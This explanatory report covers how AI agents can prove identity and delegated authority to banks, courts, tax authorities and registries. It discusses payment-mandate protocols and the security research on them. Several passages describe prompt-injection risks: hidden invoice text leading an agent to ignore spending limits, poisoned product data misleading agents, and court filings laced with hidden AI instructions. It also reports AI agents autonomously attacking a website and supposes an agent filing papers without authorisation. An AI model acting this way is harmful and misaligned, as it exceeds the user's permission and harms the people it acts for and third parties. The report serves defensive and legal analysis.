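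A bank can't hand over its legal duties to a KYA vendor either. The American identification rule lets a bank rely on another institution's checks only if that institution is a federally regulated financial institution with an anti-money-laundering programme. The two must share the customer, and the other institution must sign a contract and certify its work every year. Most KYA vendors would not qualify. A bank can still hire one to carry out checks, but under the regulators' guidance it remains responsible for mistakes by outside companies acting for it.

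It is also unclear how much a bank would learn by identifying the agent. A customer's name and date of birth stay the same for years, but a provider may replace the model behind an AI agent overnight without changing its credential. Thousands of copies may also run at once, each with different instructions. The most durable facts in a KYA record are therefore about people and companies: who runs the software, who is using it, and what that user has permitted. Banks already know how to verify the first two. They would need something like the authority check in Recommendation 10 to verify the third, and American law has never generally required that check even for human representatives.

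## Can an AI agent sign and file with courts, tax authorities and registries?

An AI agent can prepare a court paper, a tax return or a company report, and can often submit it, but cannot sign it. A person has to sign, and is then responsible for the contents. Courts and agencies receive far more documents than they can check, so they rely on the signer to have checked them. American banks care much less about who fills in an application, as long as they can identify the customer.

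### A court login as a signature

Under Rule 5(d)(3)(C) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a filing counts as a person's signature if they authorised it, it was made through their electronic-filing account, and their name is on the signature block. CustomsMobile reproduces this text as it stood in May 2026. PACER's *File a Case*, a guide from the federal courts' online records service, says every court with electronic filing treats a lawyer's login and password as a signature.

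The rule does not require the person to submit the filing herself. If a lawyer tells her AI agent to file the brief it has drafted, and it does so through her account, she has signed the brief. If the agent files while she is still considering the draft, the filing has her login and name but she has not authorised it, so the brief is arguably unsigned. Under Rule 11(a), which Counsel Stack reproduces, the court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party promptly corrects the omission. But the court will not notice the problem unless the lawyer explains that her software filed the brief without her authorisation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, for example, presumes that the person who files a document electronically has signed it.

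Lawyers normally have to file electronically, but people without a lawyer may do so only if a court order or local rule allows it. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims gives filing accounts to lawyers admitted to practise there, and to self-represented litigants only by court order, and neither group includes software.

Courts expect lawyers to share their logins with staff. Under the Northern District of California's *Local Rule 5-1*, a user may authorise "another person" to file with her login but keeps full responsibility for the document. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7* allows no one else to use a filer's login except her "authorized agent". If "agent" has its legal meaning there, it refers to a person, and a lawyer who gives her password to an AI agent breaks the rule. She could argue that software is only a tool and that she is still the one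 using the login. The judges who wrote these rules were probably thinking of paralegals, so the wording doesn't settle whether a lawyer may let an AI agent use her login.

Login security has become more pressing. In April 2026 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Michigan (2026) changed its procedures for sealed documents after what it called a recent escalation of cyberattacks on the federal filing system. In 2025 the federal courts began requiring filers to enter a code, usually from a phone app, as well as a password. This makes a stolen password less useful but, as with bank logins, it won't stop an AI agent that can read the codes.

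### The duty to check

Anyone who signs a federal court paper must also check its contents first. Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* explains that under Rule 11(b) the signer certifies, to the best of her knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", that the filing has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are warranted, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to have it later. An honest belief is therefore not enough if she did nothing to test it.

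The duty also applies to people who are not lawyers. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against a company whose president had signed a court application without a reasonable inquiry. The judiciary rewrote Rule 11 in 1993, but a court can still sanction a party who violates it.

Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without thinking about what the act means. AI has made this habit more dangerous. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described a lawyer who "simply signed his name" to a filing without reading the cases it cited. The filing contained at least eight false AI-generated citations.

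A patent case in Kansas, *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, shows how a court divides responsibility when one person uses AI and several people sign. Sandeep Seth used ChatGPT and did not verify its output. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two other lawyers, Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula, never read the documents before filing. The local lawyer, David Cooper, read them but did not check the citations, although he had found an error in an earlier brief. The judge fined Seth $5,000, Joe and Kula $3,000 each, and Cooper $1,000, according to ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions*. Someone who lets an AI agent file in her name without opening the document is in much the same position as Joe and Kula.

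Clients can suffer for such filings too. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case in which the court fined the lead lawyer $15,500. The court also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims because the evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs had taken part.

### How often courts catch AI errors

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of court decisions about false material produced by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and courts often rule months after a filing,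 so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

The database counts decisions, some of which only issue a warning. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and where a lawyer's entry gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so these numbers don't measure how often AI makes mistakes in court papers.

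Fake citations are also unusually easy to catch, because a clerk can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. An omission can hurt a defendant too, because in federal court a defendant who files an answer but doesn't deny an allegation generally admits it, except for the amount of damages. If an AI agent left out one denial, the defendant could lose even if every citation in the answer was genuine.

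### When the AI agent does the filing

No reported decision appears to involve an AI agent signing or filing a court paper on its own. The nearest example is a securities case in which the defendant, Matthew Brown, largely represented himself with the help of specialised AI agents. The agents helped him research, draft and prepare for depositions, according to his own account in Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026). The court ruled against him in part on liability, and remedies were still pending in September. Brown remained the party throughout, so the usual rules applied to him.

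In *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed a lawyer typing her questions into his phone and reading out the replies. He continued after she told him to stop. She did not sanction him, but she now bars lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI while presenting an argument or during trial, according to *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026). A footnote in her opinion gives instructions to "any AI agent reading this order". In *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (Reason, 2026), law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that such a note will necessarily affect what any program does.

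Other courts have made the person who signs responsible for checking the document. A standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to name the tool and certify "under penalty of perjury" that they have independently reviewed it. A 2026 change to Florida's court rules requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule and decided against it, according to Vaquill AI.

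Judges can also take away the means of filing, which works against software as well as people. In August 2026 a Connecticut judge withdrew a self-represented plaintiff's electronic filing access because his filings contained hidden instructions to AI systems, according to Mealey's *Judge Strips Pro Se Plaintiff Of Electronic Filing After AI Prompt Injections* (2026). In November a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing anything further himself in his case, after he had allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, 2026). An AI agent can produce a hundred motions as easily as one, so losing the filing account may be a more effective sanction than a fine.

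### Maria's answer to the customer

Maria asked her AI agent to answer a small claim from a customer. If the customer has sued her personally, she may represent herself. Unless the court forbids it, she can usually read the agent's draft, correct it, sign it and file it. Lakewood Municipal Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, for example, bans lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI to prepare any filing, with an exception for information from search engines.

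More likely, the customer has sued the bakery. In federal court and most ordinary state courts, a company must appear through a licensed lawyer, so even Maria could not sign the bakery's answer. Small claims courts have looser rules. Florida's, for example, let a company appear through a principal or an employee with written authorisation, but an AI agent is neither. Many small claims courts expect the defendant to attend on a set date rather than file a written answer. If nobody attends, the bakery could lose by default, even if the agent has drafted an excellent answer.

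In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court applied the rule against representing others without a licence when it refused to accept a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent (*Robb v. Smith*, cited in Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). The court wanted to protect the plaintiff from unskilled helpers, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that tried to appear for the bakery.

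It is less clear whether a provider practises law when its software writes a document for a user to sign. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, pending in a federal court in Illinois in October 2026, raises that question. The insurer accuses OpenAI of unauthorised practice of law, among other things. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Graciela Dela Torre to reopen a settled disability claim, and that she then used ChatGPT for two lawsuits with more than 60 filings.

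OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but argues that software predicting the next words cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool. Kalish thinks OpenAI's two positions conflict. They are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a legal form book is also useful and has no intentions. But a form book doesn't tell a particular reader that her lawyer has misled her, and licensing laws mostly restrict individual advice.

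Kalish adds that Nippon Life relied on a statute about unlicensed individuals and left out a 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services. OpenAI could therefore win without the court deciding whether the 1917 law covers chatbots. If providers lose such cases, they may stop their AI agents from drafting court papers, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Two studies Kalish cites flagged AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings.

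### Tax returns

Maria's AI agent can do even more of the work on her personal tax return. If she uses consumer software, she signs with a five-digit number she chooses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) confirms her identity from details such as her date of birth and her income on last year's return. An agent with access to her files will have both.

If she uses a paid preparer, she signs Form 8879, which authorises the firm to enter or generate her signature number. She also declares, under penalties of perjury, that she has examined a copy of the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge. The firm may not send the return until it has the signed form. An officer signs a similar form for a company. So the software and the firm can do everything except make the declaration.

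Representing Maria in a dispute with the IRS is more restricted. Form 2848, the power of attorney for tax matters, must name individuals, such as lawyers, accountants, enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) or certain relatives and employees, and each must sign a declaration of eligibility. Neither an AI agent nor its provider can represent her this way. Form 8821 lets Maria name a company to receive her tax information, so her provider could read her IRS records but not argue her case.

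Circular 230, the Treasury's code of conduct for these representatives, requires them to take care that what they submit is accurate. The government can suspend, disbar or fine those who break it. The code does not cover everyone who prepares returns, because a federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the IRS had no power to license ordinary preparers under it. Anyone who prepares returns for pay must still register for an identification number, and the preparer with primary responsibility for a return must sign it. Firms that file returns electronically must apply separately and name responsible individuals, whose backgrounds the IRS checks.

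These rules fit AI providers badly. Makers of consumer tax software normally don't sign their customers' returns, because the customers prepare them themselves. An AI agent that decides on its own whether Maria's new oven is deductible does more of what a human preparer does. The IRS could argue that the agent's provider is a paid preparer, but the provider would reply that Maria used a tool to prepare her own return.

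The taxpayer is usually liable for mistakes in either case. Carelessness can add a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, and wilfully signing a false return is a felony. Relying on someone else to file rarely excuses lateness. In *Lee v. United States* (2023), an accountant failed to get his client's electronic returns filed for three years, and a federal appeals court still held the client liable for penalties. A taxpayer whose AI agent wrongly reports that it has filed her return would probably fare no better, so she should ask for the IRS's acknowledgement.

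### Patents, securities and company registers

Specialised agencies have gone further than the courts in defining who may use their systems. The table compares three of them.

| Institution | Who may file | What counts as a signature | What the signer certifies | Penalties for a false filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patent and Trademark Office | Natural persons with their own accounts | Usually a name that the signer types personally between two slashes | That statements are true and arguments warranted, after reasonable inquiry | The Office can strike the document or end the proceedings; knowing lies are a crime |
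| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Individuals with their own credentials, authorised by the company | A typed name, backed by a signed document that the company keeps | In annual and quarterly reports, that the chief executive and finance chief have reviewed them | Civil penalties; up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certification |
| Companies House (UK) | People with an account and the company's authentication code | The code, which stands in for an officer's signature | In the yearly confirmation statement, that the company has delivered the required information | A fine if there is no reasonable excuse; up to two years in prison for a knowing falsehood |

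The Patent and Trademark Office has addressed AI most directly. In guidance from April 2024, it said that a natural person must sign every document that needs a signature, that an AI system cannot hold an account, and that a lawyer cannot sponsor one as support staff. Relying on a tool's accuracy does not count as a reasonable inquiry. In a 2021 case that did not involve AI, the Office sanctioned a Chinese filing company over more than 15,000 trademark submissions, partly because people had entered other people's signatures. An AI agent that types its user's name between the slashes of an electronic signature would create the same defect.

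The SEC changed access to its filing system, EDGAR, in September 2025. Previously, everyone who filed for a company shared one set of codes. Under the new system, EDGAR Next, each person logs in with individual credentials and a second identity check, and the company keeps a list of who may act for it. Programs can still submit documents through an interface, using tokens that authorised people generate and must renew. An AI agent could therefore send a quarterly report, and the SEC could trace it to a person or firm, but the person identified may have only set up the connection without reading the report.

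### The bakery's annual report

An annual report to a state registry briefly lists facts such as the company's address and officers. If the bakery is a Florida company, Maria's AI agent can easily fill in the online form. The filer must enter the name of an officer or other authorised person, who certifies that the information is accurate and that the electronic signature has the same effect as one made under oath. A knowing and wilful falsehood is a felony. Florida has traditionally required little more from online filers than the company's public document number, so the registry may be unable to tell whether Maria, her agent or a stranger submitted the form.

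Maria should therefore read the draft and tell the agent to file it under her name. If the agent files it without her having seen it, it has put her name to an oath she did not take. The filing might still keep the company in good standing, since the registry normally accepts a report that looks complete. She would have trouble disowning it later if she knew about the filing and left it in place.

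Britain has tried to make it harder to use a false identity in company filings. Since November 18, 2025, new company directors have had to verify their identities through the government's online service or an approved firm, such as an accountant. Existing directors had to do so by their company's next confirmation statement during the following year, and people with significant control of a company must also verify. Each person receives a personal code to use in filings. Companies House expected six to seven million people to need verification by mid-November 2026.

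If Maria ran her bakery in Bristol, her AI agent could not itself pass this check as a director. But once she had verified her identity, the agent could enter her code in every later filing that required one. The code links the filing to a real person but does not prove that she approved its contents. A later stage of the same reform is meant to cover people who deliver documents on a company's behalf, which would make it easier to trace a firm that uses AI agents to file for clients.

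### What is an unread signature worth?

When someone signs a document without reading it, the institution still knows whom to pursue. But courts ask for a signature as evidence that the document is accurate, and it is much weaker evidence if the signer hasn't read the document. How far the law makes up for this depends on whether it penalizes signers for failing to check or for lying.

Rule 11 punishes the failure to check, so Joe and Kula could not defend themselves by saying they didn't know the citations were false. The basic British offence of false filing is similar, because a director needs a reasonable excuse. But most serious American offences require the signer to know that the statement is false. A person who has read nothing may not know this, although a jury can sometimes infer knowledge from her signature. If the form declares that she examined it, as a tax return does, she has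 knowingly made at least that one false statement.

Even a duty to check may not change behaviour if the penalties are small. Suppose a careful review of a long brief takes a lawyer eight hours that she could otherwise bill at $400 an hour, or $3,200 in total. If courts catch one bad brief in twenty and fine the lawyer $3,000, skipping the review costs her an average of $150 per bad brief. A lawyer also risks her reputation and her licence, but people who represent themselves don't. Requiring an extra certificate of human review doesn't help much either, because an AI agent that can write a brief can also write the certificate.

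The signature means more when the signer can check the document quickly and knows the facts herself. Maria can confirm the bakery's address and officers in two minutes because she already knows them. But she could read a forty-page legal argument in full and still not know whether it was right.

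## How can an AI agent prove whom it acts for and within what limits?

An AI agent that logs in with Maria's password looks like Maria to the bank, and the bank can't learn from the password what limits she has set. She can write "no more than $2,000" in the agent's instructions, but only the agent sees them, and hidden text in an invoice may cause it to ignore the limit.

The agent could identify itself in the user-agent string, the line of text that Amazon wanted Perplexity's assistant to fill in. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) considers this inadequate because the website cannot verify it. Any program can write any name there. The bank needs a statement from Maria that it can check without trusting the software that delivers it.

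### Signatures and tokens

A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys. Maria's phone keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. To sign a message, the phone computes a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the text, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The bank computes the hash again from the message it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If someone has changed $2,000 to $20,000 on the way, the check fails.

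The check shows only that a particular key signed a particular text. Someone the bank trusts still has to confirm that the key is Maria's. A thief who copies a signed message can't alter it but may be able to send it again, so the bank also needs a rule against reuse.

OAuth 2.0, the standard for giving an app limited access without a password, works in four steps:

1. The app sends Maria to the bank's own login page with a list of what it wants to do.
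2. Maria logs in and approves the list.
3. The bank sends the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token.
4. The app attaches the token to each request, and the bank checks that the token is still valid and covers the request.

OAuth's designers wanted access to continue after the user had gone offline, which suits AI agents. But an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. An extension to the standard ties the token to a key, so that a thief would need both. A token's limits are usually broad categories that the bank has chosen, such as "read balances". Another extension lets an app request permission as specific as one payment of a stated amount, but the bank has to support it.

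### Three tokens

South and colleagues build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the related standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. Under OpenID Connect, an identity provider such as Google tells other websites who has logged in. The proposal adds two tokens to the one that already identifies the user:

- The user's ID token identifies Maria, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and known limitations.
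- The delegation token, which Maria signs, authorises that agent to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can reuse it for a different user or agent.

The identity provider verifies Maria's identity before she registers the agent. The bank then checks for itself that both ID tokens are genuine, that the delegation token refers to them, and that Maria signed it. It also checks that the delegation token has not expired, that she has not withdrawn it, and that the request falls within any limits she set.

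Writing the limits is harder than signing them. Ordinary software can't apply an instruction like "pay the bakery's invoices", so South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn the user's sentence into formal rules for the user to review. They would rely mainly on limits to resources, such as files and accounts, because these hold even if someone tricks the agent. For example, Maria could give the agent access to a separate account containing $3,000. But no access rule can enforce "pay only genuine invoices", because that limit describes a task rather than a resource.

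The model may mistranslate Maria's sentence, and she may not notice. The bank could ask her to approve unusual requests, but people who see too many such questions stop reading them. She might also have to authorise the agent separately at every bank, shop and registry, and her identity provider could see everywhere the agent went. South and colleagues note that credentials she holds herself and shows without contacting a central provider would be better for privacy but need more new infrastructure.

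### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, shows the user's limits to the companies that handle a purchase. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from misleading an AI agent, so they treat the agent as a possible attacker and leave the checks to conventional software.

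AP2 splits the user's permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and from which card or account, and goes to the credential provider (typically a digital wallet), the card network and the shop's payment processor.

Suppose Maria is at her desk when the agent orders flour. The mill's system signs the final order, which lists the items and price. The agent prepares both mandates, and Maria reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. She approves with her fingerprint, and a key signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the mill's signed order. If the agent or anyone else changes the order by even one bag, the hash no longer matches, and Maria's approval does not cover the new order.

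Version 0.2, from April 2026, also covers purchases made while the user is away. Maria signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a final order. The documentation gives the example of two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a program that only copies them can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The shop and the wallet each check the conditions relevant to them. They must refuse if they don't recognise a condition, and the shop can ask Maria to come back and confirm.

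The conditions fit Maria's invoices fairly well. She can set a maximum for each payment, a total budget, a list of payees, a number of payments and an expiry date. But software could misread the maximum per payment, because AP2's documentation defines it in whole cents and gives the example 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read 200,000 cents as dollars would raise Maria's limit a hundredfold.

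After the purchase, the shop signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt records the outcome and contains a hash of the closed mandate it responds to. Anyone investigating a dispute can combine the four documents to see what Maria approved, what the agent ordered and what the shop accepted. However, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long companies must keep these records, how an investigator obtains them, how to resolve the dispute or how one AI agent could pass a mandate to another. Bank of America would therefore still have to work out who is liable.

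### Recognising agents, completing orders and checking companies

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, mainly to help shops tell approved AI agents from other bots. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop looks up the agent's public key in a directory. The signature applies only to that website, expires within minutes, and indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The protocol would have resolved Amazon's complaint about software that doesn't identify itself, but a shop that recognises Maria's agent still doesn't know her $2,000 limit.

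OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It standardises how an AI agent and a shop exchange order details. The shop remains the seller and decides whether to accept the order. Stripe's version of the payment step uses a token that works only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A thief could do little with a stolen token, but the token is a weaker record of the user's wishes than a signed mandate.

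Unlike these three protocols, *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design that the identity company ChainIT posted in October 2026, focuses mainly on whether the person who set the limits had the power to do so for a company. It starts from a versioned record of who may act for the company, for what purposes and up to what amounts. An AI agent gets only part of a person's authority and never holds the final power to pay.

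In one example, Acme's finance director, Jane, may approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The system checks the current company record before each payment, so a permission Jane gave last year stops working once the company withdraws it. The system then reserves the amount against the monthly limit and issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. If two $4,000 requests arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly limit remains, the first succeeds and the second fails.

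For a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, the agent can only prepare the request. Jane and the second approver must both approve the exact details, including the destination account. If a fraudster changes the account number after Jane approves, her approval no longer applies.

| Design | What the institution can check | Total across several payments | Authority within a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' tokens | The user, the agent and the link between them | Only if the user sets a total and someone keeps count | Not the main concern |
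| AP2 | The user's conditions and the exact order | Optional budget, which a checker must track | Not the main concern |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Whether the agent is an approved one | Not the main concern | Not the main concern |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The order and a token for paying | Token limits the amount at one shop | Not the main concern |
| Blackburn and colleagues' design | The company's permission and the exact payment | Reserves the amount before paying | Checks a current company record |

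*Provable Authority* describes ChainIT's own product and gives no results from real use. Existing payment systems do not generally accept the product's credentials, so a bank or processor would have to add a check before sending each payment. But reserving money before approving a payment doesn't depend on ChainIT, and any bank that enforces a spending limit on AI agents will need something like it.

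### What researchers have found

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough security study of AP2's current version. It lists 48 threats and rates eight as high in at least one type of system. Its main finding is that an attacker can get Maria's valid signature on a purchase she did not want, without forging anything, by using false product information or a corrupted tool to mislead the agent before anyone signs. The paper cites an earlier test in which malicious content changed how a shopping agent ranked products and made it leak user data, even though the system used signed mandates.

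The danger depends partly on how companies build the system. If the user's agent and the shop's agent rely on the same outside service for prices and stock, a compromise of that service can mislead both agents. In an online marketplace, Maria may approve the marketplace's name without knowing which seller will supply the goods.

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own and successfully attacked it, covering all eight high-rated threats. They rated the threats assuming that the operator had taken no precautions. The study is good evidence that these attacks are possible, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a well-run bank.

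Reuse is easier to fix. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined cases in which someone could use a mandate again or move it to another transaction. The remedy is to tie each mandate to its context and let it work only once. In tests, each measure stopped failures that the other missed, and the checks added little delay. AP2's version 0.2 later added defences against reuse.

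Aviv and colleagues also propose that each company do its own checks instead of trusting that another has done them, and that an agent reuse an open mandate only while the total stays within the mandate's limit. They built a scanner that looks for the weaknesses relevant to a particular system. These repairs make it harder to exceed Maria's written limits, but they help less when a fraudster persuades the agent to do something the limits allow.

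### Maria's 30-day mandate

On December 1, Maria signs a mandate for her agent to pay the bakery's invoices. The mandate allows up to $2,000 per invoice and $3,000 in total, and expires after 30 days. She doesn't list the payees, because she can't predict which repairers she will need. Her wallet checks each request and keeps the running total.

The flour mill's $1,950 invoice arrives first. A week later, the agent asks to pay an oven repairer another $1,950. In January, Maria signs a new mandate on the same terms, and a fraudster sends a $1,950 invoice for flour that doesn't exist.

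| Check | The mill | The oven repairer | The fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Maria's key sign the mandate? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent named in it sign the request? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the mandate still in force? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the request match the seller's signed invoice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the amount $2,000 or less? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the new total $3,000 or less? | Yes, $1,950 | No, $3,900 | Yes, $1,950 |
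| Result | Wallet pays | Wallet refuses | Wallet pays |

The repairer's invoice may be genuine, but the wallet refuses it because paying it would exceed the cap. Maria has to approve it herself or raise the cap. If the mill's and the repairer's requests had arrived in the same second, a poorly designed wallet might have compared each with a total of zero and paid both. To prevent this, the wallet has to reserve the first $1,950 before it checks the second request. Two wallets that kept separate totals would also let both payments through, even if the requests arrived at different times.

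The fraudster passes the check because he did sign his own invoice. A list of approved payees would have stopped him, unless he had first persuaded Maria to add him. Requiring her to approve every new payee would give her a chance to notice the fraud, but she might believe the invoice too. Blackburn and colleagues accept that their design can't prevent an authorised person from being deceived about an invoice.

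In all three cases, the signature on the mandate proves that someone used Maria's key to approve those exact terms. Combined with evidence that she controlled the key, it is also good evidence that she approved them herself. It can't prove that she understood them, that the agent interpreted her wishes sensibly, or that anyone delivered flour. The terms also leave open, as her original instruction did, whether the agent may split a bill. If it had spent nothing yet, the agent could pay a $3,000 bill in two payments of $1,500, and every check would pass.

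### Public standards

Companies have moved faster than governments on shared rules. On April 28, 2026, FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkeys that replace passwords on many websites, announced work on standards for AI agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes one group drafting rules on how agents prove their identity and delegated authority, and another working on payments. The starting points are AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a compatible design that Mastercard developed with Google. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group (FIDO Alliance, 2026). That should help with adoption, but the same card networks write the rules on who pays for disputed purchases.

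The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on a concept paper about identifying AI agents and controlling their access, possibly using existing standards such as OAuth. The paper concentrated on agents that organisations run in their own systems. A bank dealing with a stranger's agent faces a harder problem, and private banks would generally not have to follow NIST's guidance.

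The European Union has gone further in giving people an official way to sign. Member states must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. People can use it to prove who they are and to make qualified electronic signatures, which EU law treats as equivalent to handwritten ones. From late 2027, banks must accept the wallet from customers who want to use it for strong authentication. The wallet identifies people and organisations, not their software, but Maria could use hers to sign a mandate.

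The European Commission proposed a separate business wallet in November 2025. A company could use it to identify itself, sign documents and exchange them with public authorities. If the wallet also showed who may represent the company, it could use official records to fill much of the gap that *Provable Authority* addresses.

UK Finance, the British banking trade body, has asked for clearer rules on digital verification. *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (Liang, 2026) connects the request to new questions about authorisation, delegation, liability and trust. A common technical format would help with authorisation and delegation, but an authority with power over banks would have to settle liability.

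### Does a mandate count as legal evidence of authority?

An American court would very probably admit a mandate as evidence, since E-SIGN and UETA recognize electronic signatures. The Federal Rules of Evidence also let a qualified person certify many electronic records in writing, so a witness may not have to explain the hashes in court.

How much the mandate proves depends on who signed it. If Maria signed it herself and the agent showed it to the mill, the mill has a statement from Maria about what her agent may do. On the agency view, that statement can support apparent authority. South and colleagues expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for apparent authority, since the mill could check the real permission. Verifiable delegation would also make apparent authority easier to prove if the permission was faulty.

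AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign on the user's behalf after she approves the terms on the provider's screen. The mill's only evidence that Maria agreed is then the provider's statement. A court would want the provider's records, or evidence that Maria had told the mill to rely on that provider.

AP2's privacy rules may also keep the mill from seeing the $2,000 limit, which is in the payment mandate sent to the wallet and the payment processor. This stops the mill from learning how much Maria is willing to pay, but the mill may then reasonably believe the agent can order $2,600 worth of flour. The wallet would block the payment, but the bakery could still owe the money. Maria could argue that the processor's knowledge counts as the mill's because the processor works for the mill, but she might lose. If she wants the limit to protect her in a dispute with the mill, she should tell the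 mill about it.

When a company authorises an agent, the signer must have had the authority to give. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show technical authorisation but not the legal authority behind it or whether anyone validly granted it. If the bakery's bookkeeper signs a mandate without permission, every signature check will succeed, and the bakery may still not be bound. Blycha and colleagues want software to resolve such questions each time the agent acts. That would be valuable for large automatic payments, but courts have long used board minutes and witnesses to decide afterwards who could sign for a company. Blackburn and colleagues are more cautious and do not claim that their own records will guarantee enforceability or admissibility.

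A mandate is also not a power of attorney, so Maria can't use power-of-attorney laws to force a bank to accept it. If the bank does accept it, the $2,000 limit could serve as the written restriction that Article 4A allows a customer to place on payments from the bakery's account. If the mill agrees to check each order against the mandate, that check could count as an agreed security procedure under UETA.

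The mandate would probably count against Maria in a dispute over the $1,950 fraud. She could tell the bank that she never wanted to pay a fraudster, but the bank would have her signed permission for the agent to pay any invoice of that size.

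## Could identity checks serve as points of oversight over AI agents?

Maria's mandate exists to protect the bakery. Some researchers want institutions to run similar checks to protect everyone else from AI agents. They point out that an AI agent can't do much in the economy by itself. It needs a payment company to move money, a data centre to run on, a registry to register a company and a court to issue a court order. Each of these institutions could refuse to help until it has the name of a person who will answer for the agent.

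Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) give a recent reason for wanting identity checks on AI agents. OpenAI's AI agents autonomously carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, but the next one may not be traceable. Victims would have nobody to sue if a criminal hid his part in launching an agent, or if an agent with no human behind it ran on poorly monitored computers.

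### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises:

- The AI agent can get the resource only by passing the check.
- The check leads to a real person, not to a false name or to somebody paid to lend his own.
- Someone reviews what the agent is doing.
- The institution can withdraw its permission, and the agent then loses the resource.

Courts and company registries fit the first premise best, because nobody else can issue a judgment or create a company. Money fits it badly, since a program can hold the key to a stablecoin. Computing power is in between. Many companies rent it out, and a small enough model will run on a home computer.

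Registries do much worse on the third premise. Florida's registry may accept the bakery's annual report without anyone reading it. Banks usually satisfy the fourth premise because they can close an account, but closing it doesn't recover money that has already left.

An institution doesn't always need all four. It needs only the first two to find out who was behind a fraud, and it can do this afterwards. To prevent the fraud, it also needs a person or reliable software to notice it in time.

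### Tracing, limiting, pausing and stopping

A check can do four different things to an AI agent, and existing rules already do each of them somewhere, usually for another reason.

| What the check does | Example today | Original purpose |
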